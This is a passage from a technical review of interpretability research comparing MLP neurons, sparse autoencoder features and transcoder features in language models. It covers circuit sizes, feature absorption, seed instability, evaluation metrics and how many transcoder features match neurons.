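In a blind comparison, one of the researchers judged 50 neurons, 50 SAE features and 50 transcoder features by the ten texts that activated each most strongly. Eight neurons, nine SAE features and eleven transcoder features represented a concept beyond particular words or punctuation. The researcher could not interpret 36 neurons, 35 SAE features and 23 transcoder features. One annotator and 50 units of each kind are too few to settle a small difference. But about 70% of both the neurons and the SAE features in this sample were uninterpretable, which undercuts the assumption that SAE features are mostly clear and neurons mostly are not.

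### Small circuits made of neurons

A unit can also be useful for its role in a computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many units are needed to account for a behaviour. A circuit is a subset of the model's units that suffices for a task. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a standard benchmark of subject–verb agreement, in which the model should continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". For each of the benchmark's four sentence templates, they selected units using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others.

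The measure of behaviour, m, is the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. To test a circuit, the researchers mean-ablated every unit outside it and calculated

(m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none),

where m_none is the value with all units ablated. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.8 for the circuit, the score is 0.95. Arora and colleagues call this score faithfulness, but it concerns only the output. They also ablated the circuit and kept the rest. The same formula should then give a score near 0, since otherwise the remaining units can do the task too.

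Two changes made neurons competitive with SAE features. The first was to use the MLP layer's hidden neurons. Earlier circuit studies had compared dictionary features with the coordinates of the layer's output, which they called neurons but which are not a privileged basis. Circuits made of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. This is good evidence that the privileged basis makes a practical difference, and it means that the earlier studies used a weak baseline.

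The second was a better way to choose the neurons. The older method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the paired sentence and averages the gradient of m along the way. The newer method, RelP, needs a single gradient. It holds the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the nonlinear factor of each gate at their values for the given input. A gated neuron then computes s·g·u, with s constant and g and u linear in x. Multiplying the gradient of this product by x gives

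s·g·u + s·u·g = 2a,

which is twice the neuron's activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product. Without this correction, the credit along a path would double at every gated layer. A neuron's score is the change in its activation between the two sentences times the corrected gradient of m. The approximation serves only to rank neurons, and the researchers tested the resulting circuits in the unmodified model.

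With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, roughly matching circuits of SAE features. The model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 at every token position. Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in Gemma-2 2B and 9B.

Identifying 200 neurons does not by itself explain the behaviour. The connections were far less sparse than the neurons, and the researchers needed about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons to recover just over 80% of the behaviour. Some neuron descriptions were also unhelpful. One of the top neurons for the word "secretaries" is described in terms of chemical production processes. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a critique of weight-sparse models, warns that searching for ever smaller circuits with good task scores can produce misleading explanations. It concerns a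 different kind of model and selection method, but Arora and colleagues also judge circuits by size and task score.

Their second experiment looked at the intermediate steps in naming the capital of the state containing Dallas, where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had traced this computation in one of their models with cross-layer transcoders. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups that matched the earlier study's categories. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group led it to name capitals of other states. A single neuron, which responds to "is" in statements about state capitals, could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such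 questions.

The researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand, so the neurons match the earlier categories partly because the researchers were looking for those categories. They also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit at many token positions. The steering results are stronger evidence, because steering a neuron with an irrelevant description would be unlikely to change the answer in the predicted way.

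### Does a neuron with two concepts compute a relation?

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) offers another explanation for polysemanticity. A neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" may be computing something about the combination, such as "fashionable", instead of storing two unrelated features to save space. If so, splitting the neuron into two features would lose the combined meaning.

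Whether a neuron does this depends on how it responds to the two concepts together. Let l be 1 when "late" is present and 0 otherwise, and let p be the same for "party". The interaction is the neuron's response to both concepts, minus its responses to each alone, plus its response to neither.

| Neuron's activation | Neither | "Late" only | "Party" only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
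| ReLU(l + p) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| ReLU(l + p − 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(l + p − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| l·p | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron in the first row responds to both concepts but only adds them up. Those in the last two rows detect the combination but would not look polysemantic, since neither concept alone activates them. Only the neuron in the second row both looks polysemantic and computes something about the pair. Establishing a relation therefore requires comparing all four cases, since finding two concepts among a neuron's top texts is not evidence of one.

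A gated neuron multiplies two readings of its input, so it can relate two concepts. If its gate reads "late" and its input weights read "party" minus "meeting", its activation is positive for a late party and negative for a late meeting, so it adds its writing vector in the first case and subtracts it in the second. But a product of two different readings does not always relate two concepts. Gerstner and Schütze found that in many gated neurons, the gate and input weights are nearly perpendicular but still appear to represent the same concept, which they call double checking.

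Claflin's own experiments used dictionary features rather than single neurons. He trained a dictionary of 50,000 features on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the dictionary's reconstruction error from a weighted sum of the features and from their products. This reduced the error by 23%, but the weighted sum, which cannot represent interactions, accounted for 95.5% of the improvement. When he trained the dictionary and the second model together, the weighted sum alone reduced the distortion of the language model's predictions by 50.9%, and adding the products increased that reduction only to 51.9%. He did find a statistically significant interaction between formality and emotion (p = 0.027), but in a unit he had selected from 7,500 for its sensitivity to those two properties. These results are weak support for the claim that relations explain polysemanticity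 in general.

The addition experiments by Arora and colleagues provide better examples in actual neurons. They used 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit of the sum, they found at least one neuron whose contribution to the answer distinguished that digit from the others with high accuracy. Neither number alone determines the last digit, so these neurons carry information about a relation between the two. As a check, they looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which has no obvious use in decimal addition, and found none. However, a neuron might only respond to a sum that earlier layers have already computed.

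*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) studied factual relations, such as the one between a company and its CEO. It found that most of the neurons it identified in a 13-billion-parameter model were associated with either a concept or a relation, and few with both. This is a different sense of "relation", but the result does not suggest that neurons usually combine the two roles.

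We can also distinguish the two explanations by how often the concepts occur together. Superposition works best for features that rarely coincide, whereas a relation between two concepts is useful only when both are present. The neuron that Bricken and colleagues described, which responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean, fits superposition much better because those kinds of text seldom appear together.

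## Learning a dictionary of sparse features

If a model stores its features in superposition, there are more feature directions than neurons, and the architecture does not list them. Researchers have to estimate them from activations. They assume that an activation vector x is approximately

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction of length one, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i. There are more directions than dimensions, but only a few of the strengths are above zero for any given x. Dictionary learning is the problem of finding both the directions and the strengths when only the vectors x are known.

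Many sets of directions can rebuild the same vectors exactly, so researchers look for one that needs few active features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates the strengths with an encoder and rebuilds the vector with a decoder:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each row of W_enc is a feature's encoder direction, and each column of W_dec is its decoder direction. This is the same form as an MLP layer, with dictionary features in place of neurons. In the original design, σ is ReLU and training minimises

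‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty. A larger λ makes fewer features active. Training fixes the length of every decoder direction at one. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve all activations and double the length of all decoder directions, which would lower the penalty without making the activations sparser.

The L1 penalty makes feature strengths come out too low, an effect called shrinkage. If a single feature has a true strength of 2 and λ is 0.4, the loss is (2 − f)² + 0.4f, which is lowest at f = 1.8. Two later designs avoid this by controlling the number of active features instead of their strength. TopK keeps the k largest encoder readings for each input and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold, sets readings below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Its penalty is based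 on the number of active features, which does not change smoothly as the weights change, so training has to use an approximate gradient.

A small example has five directions in a plane, 72° apart, each used as both an encoder and a decoder direction. If the input is the first direction with a strength of 2, so that x = (2, 0), the five readings are 2, 0.62, −1.62, −1.62 and 0.62. The two readings of 0.62 are interference.

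| Rule | Activations | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU without a bias | (2, 0.62, 0, 0, 0.62) | (2.38, 0) | 0.15 |
| ReLU with a bias of −0.62 | (1.38, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1.38, 0) | 0.38 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 | (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| TopK with k = 1 | (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |

With ReLU, the bias that removes the interference also reduces the correct activation. A larger encoder weight could compensate for this at only one strength. JumpReLU is exact here for any strength between 1 and about 3.2. Above that, the interference also passes the threshold. TopK works for any strength but would drop one feature if two were active. A variant called BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active features across a batch, so complicated inputs can use more.

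Large dictionaries also tend to have many dead features, which never activate and so stop learning. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of features can die. In a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, 7% were dead when the encoder started as the transpose of the decoder and an extra loss trained dead features on the remaining error.

### Changing what the dictionary reconstructs

An SAE trained on the residual stream finds features that any earlier layer may have written, so it shows what information is present at that depth but not which layer added it. An SAE trained on the hidden layer of an MLP describes each feature as a combination of neurons. Multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the MLP's output matrix gives the feature's effect on the residual stream.

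For attention, researchers can concatenate the outputs of all the heads and train an SAE on the combined vector. A feature's reading is then a sum with one term per head. Each head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so the reading also splits by position. These terms show which heads and earlier tokens activated the feature, taking the attention weights as fixed.

None of these SAEs describes how a layer turns its input into its output. One could train an SAE on each side of an MLP layer, but the effect of an input feature on an output feature would still depend on which neurons happened to be active. A transcoder avoids this by changing the target. It reads the MLP layer's input x and learns to reproduce the layer's output y:

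f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec, with loss ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty.

In effect, a transcoder replaces the MLP layer with a much wider one in which few units are active at a time. A feature's encoder direction describes what it reads from the residual stream, and its decoder direction describes what it writes. The two directions can be unrelated, as they can for a neuron.

A cross-layer transcoder extends this to all of the model's layers. Each feature reads the stream at one layer but has a separate decoder direction for that layer and for every later one. The reconstructed output of layer 5, for example, sums the contributions of active features that read at layers 1 to 5. If several successive layers strengthen the same feature, separate transcoders need a chain of similar features, one per layer, while a cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature. The shorter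 description may be easier to read, but it can skip steps that the model performs.

### From transcoders to attribution graphs

Transcoders make it simple to calculate how one feature affects another. Suppose an earlier feature has activation aᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, and a later feature has encoder direction eⱼ. Through the residual stream, the earlier feature directly contributes

aᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

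to the later feature's reading, with the normalisation divisor held fixed. The dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights, and only aᵢ changes with the text. Shi and colleagues credit this result to Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), who introduced it with the transcoder method.

An attribution graph collects these contributions for one prompt. Researchers run the model, replace each MLP layer's output with the transcoder's, and add back the difference between the two. These differences, called error terms, ensure that the replacement gives exactly the original predictions. Researchers then hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for the prompt, which makes every path between features linear. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens, and its edges are the contributions. For instance,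 if a feature's reading is 2.0, the edges into it might be 1.5 from an earlier feature (an activation of 3 times a dot product of 0.5), 0.8 from a token and −0.3 from an error term. Because the graph can have a huge number of edges, researchers usually prune it to the nodes that most influence the output.

The arithmetic is exact for the replacement on that prompt, but large error nodes leave part of the computation uninterpreted. With the attention weights fixed, the analysis also doesn't explain why each head attended where it did.

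### Two measures of fit

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the reconstruction error with the total variation of the activations:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and always guessing the mean gives 1. The second measure tests the effect on the model's predictions. Researchers put x̂ in place of x, run the remaining layers, and compare the new token probabilities q with the original probabilities p:

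KL(p‖q) = sum over tokens of p ln(p/q).

This Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the predictions are the same. For a transcoder, both measures apply to the MLP layer's output y instead of x.

The two can disagree because FVU weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, while KL weights it by how much later layers use it. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates. The first has a variance of 100 and no effect on the output. The second is 1 or −1, and the logit difference between two tokens is four times its value. A reconstruction that loses only the second coordinate has an FVU of about 0.01, but it changes probabilities of 98% and 2% to 50% each, which gives a KL of 0.60. A reconstruction that loses only the first has an FVU of 0.99 and a KL of zero.

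Something like this happens in real models. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which Braun and colleagues (2024) trained some SAEs to reconstruct activations and others to preserve the model's output. One ordinary SAE used 593 features for a cluster around a high-variance direction that barely affected the output after the first token. An SAE trained on the output, with an added term for reconstructing later activations, used two features for it. But when Braun and colleagues trained on the output alone, the features differed between runs and the later layers computed the output in a different way. A low KL therefore doesn't by itself show that a dictionary is faithful.

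### The 2023 results

Two groups showed in 2023 that SAEs find interpretable features in language models. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs of several sizes on 8 billion activation vectors and focused on one with 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The neuron most correlated with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

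To compare features with neurons more generally, one of the researchers scored the interpretability of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the researchers considered anything that scored above 8 quite interpretable. They also had the language model Claude describe each feature or neuron and use the description to judge which tokens that unit promoted. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

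The gap is much wider than the one Ye and colleagues later found in larger models, which may be partly because the two tests sampled texts differently. Bricken and colleagues sampled texts from the whole range of each unit's activations, because they had found that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when one reads only the texts that activate them most strongly. Ye and colleagues used only the top ten texts in their human comparison.

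Replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to reducing the prediction loss. A much larger dictionary, with 131,072 features, preserved 94.5%.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They scored features with the method Bills and colleagues had used for neurons, in which a perfect score is 1. Dictionary features scored well above the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by principal and independent component analysis. This advantage shrank with depth and almost disappeared in the final layer. Scores varied even in early layers, where the first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

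The coordinates of the residual stream are also a weaker baseline than MLP neurons, because the architecture does not privilege them. A second experiment is more persuasive. The researchers gave the model sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", which it had to complete with the right name, and changed its answer by editing its activations. They needed to edit fewer dictionary features than principal components to get the same effect.

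### Splitting and absorption

In the study of the one-layer model, the smallest dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text. A dictionary eight times larger had three base64 features, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features that smaller dictionaries summarize. On this view, splitting is harmless because researchers can choose the level of detail.

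Feature absorption is more troublesome, because a feature with a clear meaning stops activating on some of the inputs that fit it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that the sparsity penalty causes this when one feature implies another. For example, the token "short" starts with S. If the two properties have perpendicular directions s and t and each has strength 1, a dictionary with one feature for each has an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 on that token. If the "short" feature instead has the direction (s + t)/√2, the "starts with S" feature can stay off. The reconstruction is still perfect with a single activation of √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41. TopK similarly encourages absorption, because absorbing a feature frees one of the k places.

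In a small simulation with four known features, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption affected that pair but not the other two.

They found the same pattern in Gemma-2 2B. One feature seemed to detect tokens that start with S but did not activate on "short", where a feature for that word was active. The "short" feature's alignment with the S direction was about a fifth as strong as the main feature's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of that direction. Removing the "short" feature made the model worse at naming the first letter. After they took the S direction out of the "short" feature, removing the feature no longer had much effect.

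Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of SAEs and detected absorption in all of them. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main features don't activate at all and a single other feature takes their place.

One response to absorption has been to change how SAEs are trained. Matryoshka SAEs require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself, then a larger part, and so on. General features in the first part have to stay active because the first reconstruction can't use the specialised features that come later. According to Shi and colleagues, this cut absorption of first-letter features in Gemma-2 2B from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. So absorption is not inevitable, but the nested structure is the researchers' choice, and Matryoshka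 SAEs did no better than other designs on board-game models whose true features are known.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

If SAEs found a model's true units, larger dictionaries should eventually converge on a fixed set of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving features between SAEs of different sizes. For GPT-2 small, they called a feature of the larger SAE novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller one. Doubling a dictionary from 768 to 1,536 features produced 657 novel features. Adding novel features to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed information.

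However, a larger dictionary may only add features for combinations of properties that a smaller one already represents. Suppose activations encode three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, can represent every combination, with two active for a blue square. Nine features, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours nine even though colour and shape vary independently.

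To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt the Albert Einstein feature from features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E, among others. Given the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time.

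This is good evidence that many directions share interpretable parts, but weaker evidence that the parts are the real units, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions. A model could also use "Einstein" as a single unit even if its direction resembles a sum. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, and they do not claim to have found better units.

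The result also depends on the random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs from different starting weights on the same data in the same order. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both methods gave it the same match, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their 32,768 features. For Llama 3 8B, the dictionaries had 131,000 features and shared 30% of them.

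Each dictionary might contain a different part of one long list of true features. Some unshared features had clear meanings, which fits this explanation. But training more SAEs did not quickly complete the list. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

Bricken and colleagues had been more optimistic, partly because features recurred across two separately trained models. The typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Their test was more lenient, since several features could share a counterpart and only activations had to match. They also used smaller dictionaries and the L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose found that both increase agreement. Longer training also increased agreement, and the features active most often tended to recur in every run. The disagreement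 between seeds therefore varies with the training method, but at the scale of Llama 3 8B one cannot treat a single dictionary as the list of the model's features.

### Can dictionary features detect known concepts better?

A dictionary could be useful without being unique. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether SAEs help to detect a known concept from a model's activations. It used 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, including whether a headline made the front page and whether one sentence implies another. The SAE method selected up to 128 features that differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, applied directly to the activations.

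The researchers tested whether adding the SAE method to the baselines improved accuracy, choosing the best method for each dataset on separate validation data. On Gemma-2 9B with plenty of training data, they chose the SAE method for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average accuracy fell slightly. Adding it also gave no consistent benefit when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. Validation data would mislead when labels were wrong or the type of text changed, so in those cases they compared the SAE method directly with logistic regression, and it did no better. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did not respond to the French translation.

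Other studies were more favourable to SAE features. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues found that they had a slight advantage on one dataset, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they used the highest activation instead, on 60 datasets, the SAE method's win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also combine information from all tokens. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported better results on safety-related datasets, again against baselines that used only one token.

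The SAE had one success, on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where a single feature showed that many labels were wrong. Ordinary logistic regression could also find such errors, but the feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

These results are better evidence about whether the features help a classifier than about whether they are real. The encoder computes its features from the same activations that the baselines use, so it cannot add information. It can only make the right pattern easier to learn, and Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might help only a little. They also cite a study in which removing SAE features worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions when labelled data was scarce.

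Another defence is that SAEs should be used to discover unknown concepts rather than to detect known ones. Peng and colleagues (2025) take this position in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. Training a classifier requires someone to name the concept and label examples first, whereas the dictionary learned a feature for base64-encoded ASCII without anyone specifying that concept.

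### How to evaluate a dictionary

Discovery is harder to score than classification because there is no list of right answers, and the usual substitutes for one can mislead. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence that training has found the model's features.

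Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that researchers have accumulated measures without stating what a good dictionary should do. They propose five requirements: each feature should represent one concept, no two features should represent the same concept, the dictionary should cover all the relevant concepts, no feature should be dead, and few features should be active at once.

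They also object to averages that weight every feature equally. For each input, they define a feature's dominance as its share of the total activation. Across the SAEs they examined, the ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation per input, and in some SAEs for more than 30%. The most dominant features were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest, so an average over thousands of rare features can make a dictionary look better than it is in use. In sparser SAEs, a few features generally accounted for more of the activation.

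Common tests can also miss polysemanticity in rare features. If a feature responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only 0.01% of tokens, a random sample of test passages will probably contain neither. Any description that predicts "inactive" would then look accurate.

Dominance has the same limitation as FVU, because a large activation may lie along a direction that later layers ignore. To require one feature per concept, researchers must also have settled how finely to divide concepts, and the experiments with larger dictionaries and meta-SAEs suggest that this is partly a matter of choice. Zhang and Wang describe their requirements as necessary but not sufficient for showing that the model uses a feature.

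## How many learned features are neurons

A transcoder imitates an MLP layer, which is already an exact sum over neurons. So before asking which concepts a transcoder has found, one can ask how many of its features are simply the layer's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked this about 13 publicly available transcoders, trained on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, to learn what transcoder features offer that neurons do not. Earlier, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) had found transcoder features significantly more interpretable than SAE features.

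### One reading direction for each sign

A transcoder feature has a single encoder direction, but a gated neuron has two sets of reading weights, so the two can't be compared directly. Write w_gate for the gate weights and w_up for the input weights, usually called the up weights, so that g = w_gate·x and u = w_up·x. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, and the activation σ(g)·u is approximately g·u. The direction in which x has to move to raise this product fastest is its gradient,

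u w_gate + g w_up.

Strong activations nearly always have a positive g, while u is about equally often positive and negative. If g and u are also similar in size, the gradient points along w_up + w_gate when u is positive and along w_up − w_gate when u is negative. The same two directions appear if one rewrites the product:

g·u = ¼(u + g)² − ¼(u − g)².

With g = 3 and u = 3, the sum g + u is 6, the difference u − g is 0 and the product is 9. With u = −3, the sum is 0, the difference is −6 and the product is −9. So a strong positive activation comes from a large reading along the sum of the weights, and a strong negative activation comes from a large negative reading along their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these two directions the neuron's effective encoders.

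The approximation gets worse when one reading is much larger than the other. With g = 6, u = 1 and perpendicular weight vectors of equal length, the gradient has a cosine similarity of only 0.81 with w_up + w_gate. However, for 300 neurons in three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average direction at high activations roughly matched the prediction.

Each neuron then counts as two units, one for each sign, with opposite writing vectors. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons and therefore 20,480 such units. To make them sparse, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the k activations with the largest absolute values at each token and set the rest to zero, with k between 32 and 128. A single threshold would not work for all layers, because activations in Qwen 3 grow about tenfold from early to late layers. The pruned layer is in effect a narrow transcoder that needs no extra training.

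A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder is close to one of a neuron's effective encoders and its decoder is close to the same neuron's writing vector. "Close" means a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the experiment. In most of the transcoders, these features form a visibly separate cluster. Chance can't explain the cluster, since random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. But a similarity of 0.7 leaves about half of a vector's squared length in other directions, so a neuron feature need not be a copy of the neuron.

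A separate check, on a sample of features in Gemma 3 4B, used the matching neuron's activation to predict which tokens the feature was active on. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the median score was 0.96 for features with an encoder similarity between 0.70 and 0.85, and 0.32 for those between 0.50 and 0.70. The second group had only 15 features, but the result still makes matches near the lower cutoff less convincing than those above 0.70.

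### Common in late layers, rare in the dictionary

The table shows results for the sparser Gemma 3 transcoders, each with 262,144 features per layer. The first two columns of numbers are for one layer, two thirds of the way through the model, with a cutoff of 0.6. The last two are averages over each half of the model, with a cutoff of 0.7.

| Model | Share of dictionary | Share of activations | Activations, first half | Activations, second half |
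|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |

Neuron features make up a much larger share of activations than of the dictionary because they are active more than ten times as often as other features. The claim that they account for over half of activations in late layers holds for the chosen layer in most of the models. When their share is averaged over the second half of the layers, the claim holds for seven of the 13 transcoders, and the average for Qwen 3 1.7B is only 14%.

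The dictionaries all have the same width, while the number of neurons per layer rises with model size from 6,912 to 21,504, so a larger part of the dictionary can match a neuron in larger models. Shabalin and Piotrowski give this explanation for the growth in the dictionary share. The share of activations grows steadily with model size at the selected layer, but not in the averages over the second half.

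A feature can be active often without affecting the output much, so they also counted neuron features in attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the feature nodes in every transcoder except the one for Llama 3.2 1B, which had about 38%. For Gemma 3 4B, the share stayed between 56% and 61% however strictly they pruned the graph. In the first third of the layers, the share was at most 33% and generally fell with stricter pruning.

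Overlap between learned features and neurons isn't automatic, though one would expect some because the transcoder learns from the neurons' combined output. In a toy experiment, new MLP layers with the same gated design were trained to imitate one layer of Gemma 3 4B. At full width, the imitation could have copied every neuron, but it matched only 72.6% of them at a cutoff of 0.7. At an eighth of the width, it matched only 0.9% but still explained about 85% of the variance of the layer's output.

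### Comparing local linear maps

It is harder to measure whether a transcoder computes its output in the same way as the layer it replaces. Suppose a layer outputs its first input coordinate, and the first two coordinates are always equal in the data. A transcoder that outputs the second coordinate would match the layer on all the data, but changing only that coordinate would change the transcoder's output and not the layer's. A research note in the Transformer Circuits Thread studies this kind of mismatch in a toy model that computes absolute values.

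The Jacobian, the matrix of rates of change, exposes the difference. In the example, the layer's Jacobian is (1, 0) and the transcoder's is (0, 1). For a gated MLP at input x, it is a sum with one outer product per neuron:

J_MLP = Σᵢ dᵢ (σ′(gᵢ) uᵢ w_gate,ᵢ + σ(gᵢ) w_up,ᵢ)ᵀ.

For a transcoder, it is a sum over the features active on that input, with decoder directions d_f and encoder directions e_f:

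J_TC = Σ_f d_f e_fᵀ.

Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, each treated as one long vector. It is 0 in the example, but would be 0.71 for a transcoder that reads the average of the two coordinates, with Jacobian (0.5, 0.5). Shabalin and Piotrowski take the measure from *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues.

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder and its neuron features alone each had an alignment of about 0.3 with the MLP, while the remaining features reached about 0.05. The pattern was similar in the late layers of all six Gemma 3 transcoders measured, except that the non-neuron features aligned somewhat better in the last few layers. Keeping only the original layer's most active neurons, as many as the transcoder had active features, gave an alignment 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the full transcoder's.

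This result follows partly from the definitions. The MLP's Jacobian is a sum of neuron terms, so a feature selected for its closeness to one neuron starts with an advantage over a feature that blends twenty. The non-neuron features could still have matched the map jointly if their blends had added up to the right sum, but they mostly did not.

The test also covers only first-order effects, meaning the effects of input changes so small that the same features stay active. Interventions on a model usually make large changes, which switch features on and off, and a feature that looks irrelevant to the local slope might then affect the output. The study did not test faithfulness under such interventions.

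### Seeds and starting weights

SAEs trained from different random seeds share only a minority of their features. To find out which transcoder features recur, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the seed within each pair. They counted a feature as recurring if its encoder and decoder similarities to some feature in the other run were both above 0.7.

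| Transcoder | Width | Neuron features | Recurring features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32,000 | 8,100 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| TopK | 256,000 | 14,200 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| TopK | 1 million | 11,500 | 22,000 | 10,500 |
| JumpReLU | 262,000 | 13,000 | 67,000 | about 13,000 |

With TopK, nearly all neuron features recur, and at most dictionary widths they are the majority of recurring features. A dictionary about 30 times wider has only slightly more than twice as many recurring features, roughly as many as the layer has signed neurons. SAEs trained on the same layer's output behaved similarly, with 83% of neuron features recurring, compared with 1.2% of other features.

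With JumpReLU, neuron features again recur almost without exception, but here they are only about a fifth of the features that recur. About 54,000 features recur in a second run without matching any neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for them. These features seriously weaken the paper's summary claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP, especially as most of the 13 public transcoders use JumpReLU. If recurrence is evidence for neuron features, it is also evidence for these, though it doesn't prove that the model uses a feature, since the training method could bias both runs in the same way.

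The evidence from how far features move during training is similarly divided. In a TopK transcoder, the encoders of neuron features ended up roughly perpendicular to their random starting directions. The other encoders kept a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with theirs, so nearly a quarter of a typical encoder's squared length still lay along its starting direction. In a JumpReLU transcoder with starting weights on the same scale, most live features moved substantially, whether or not they matched a neuron.

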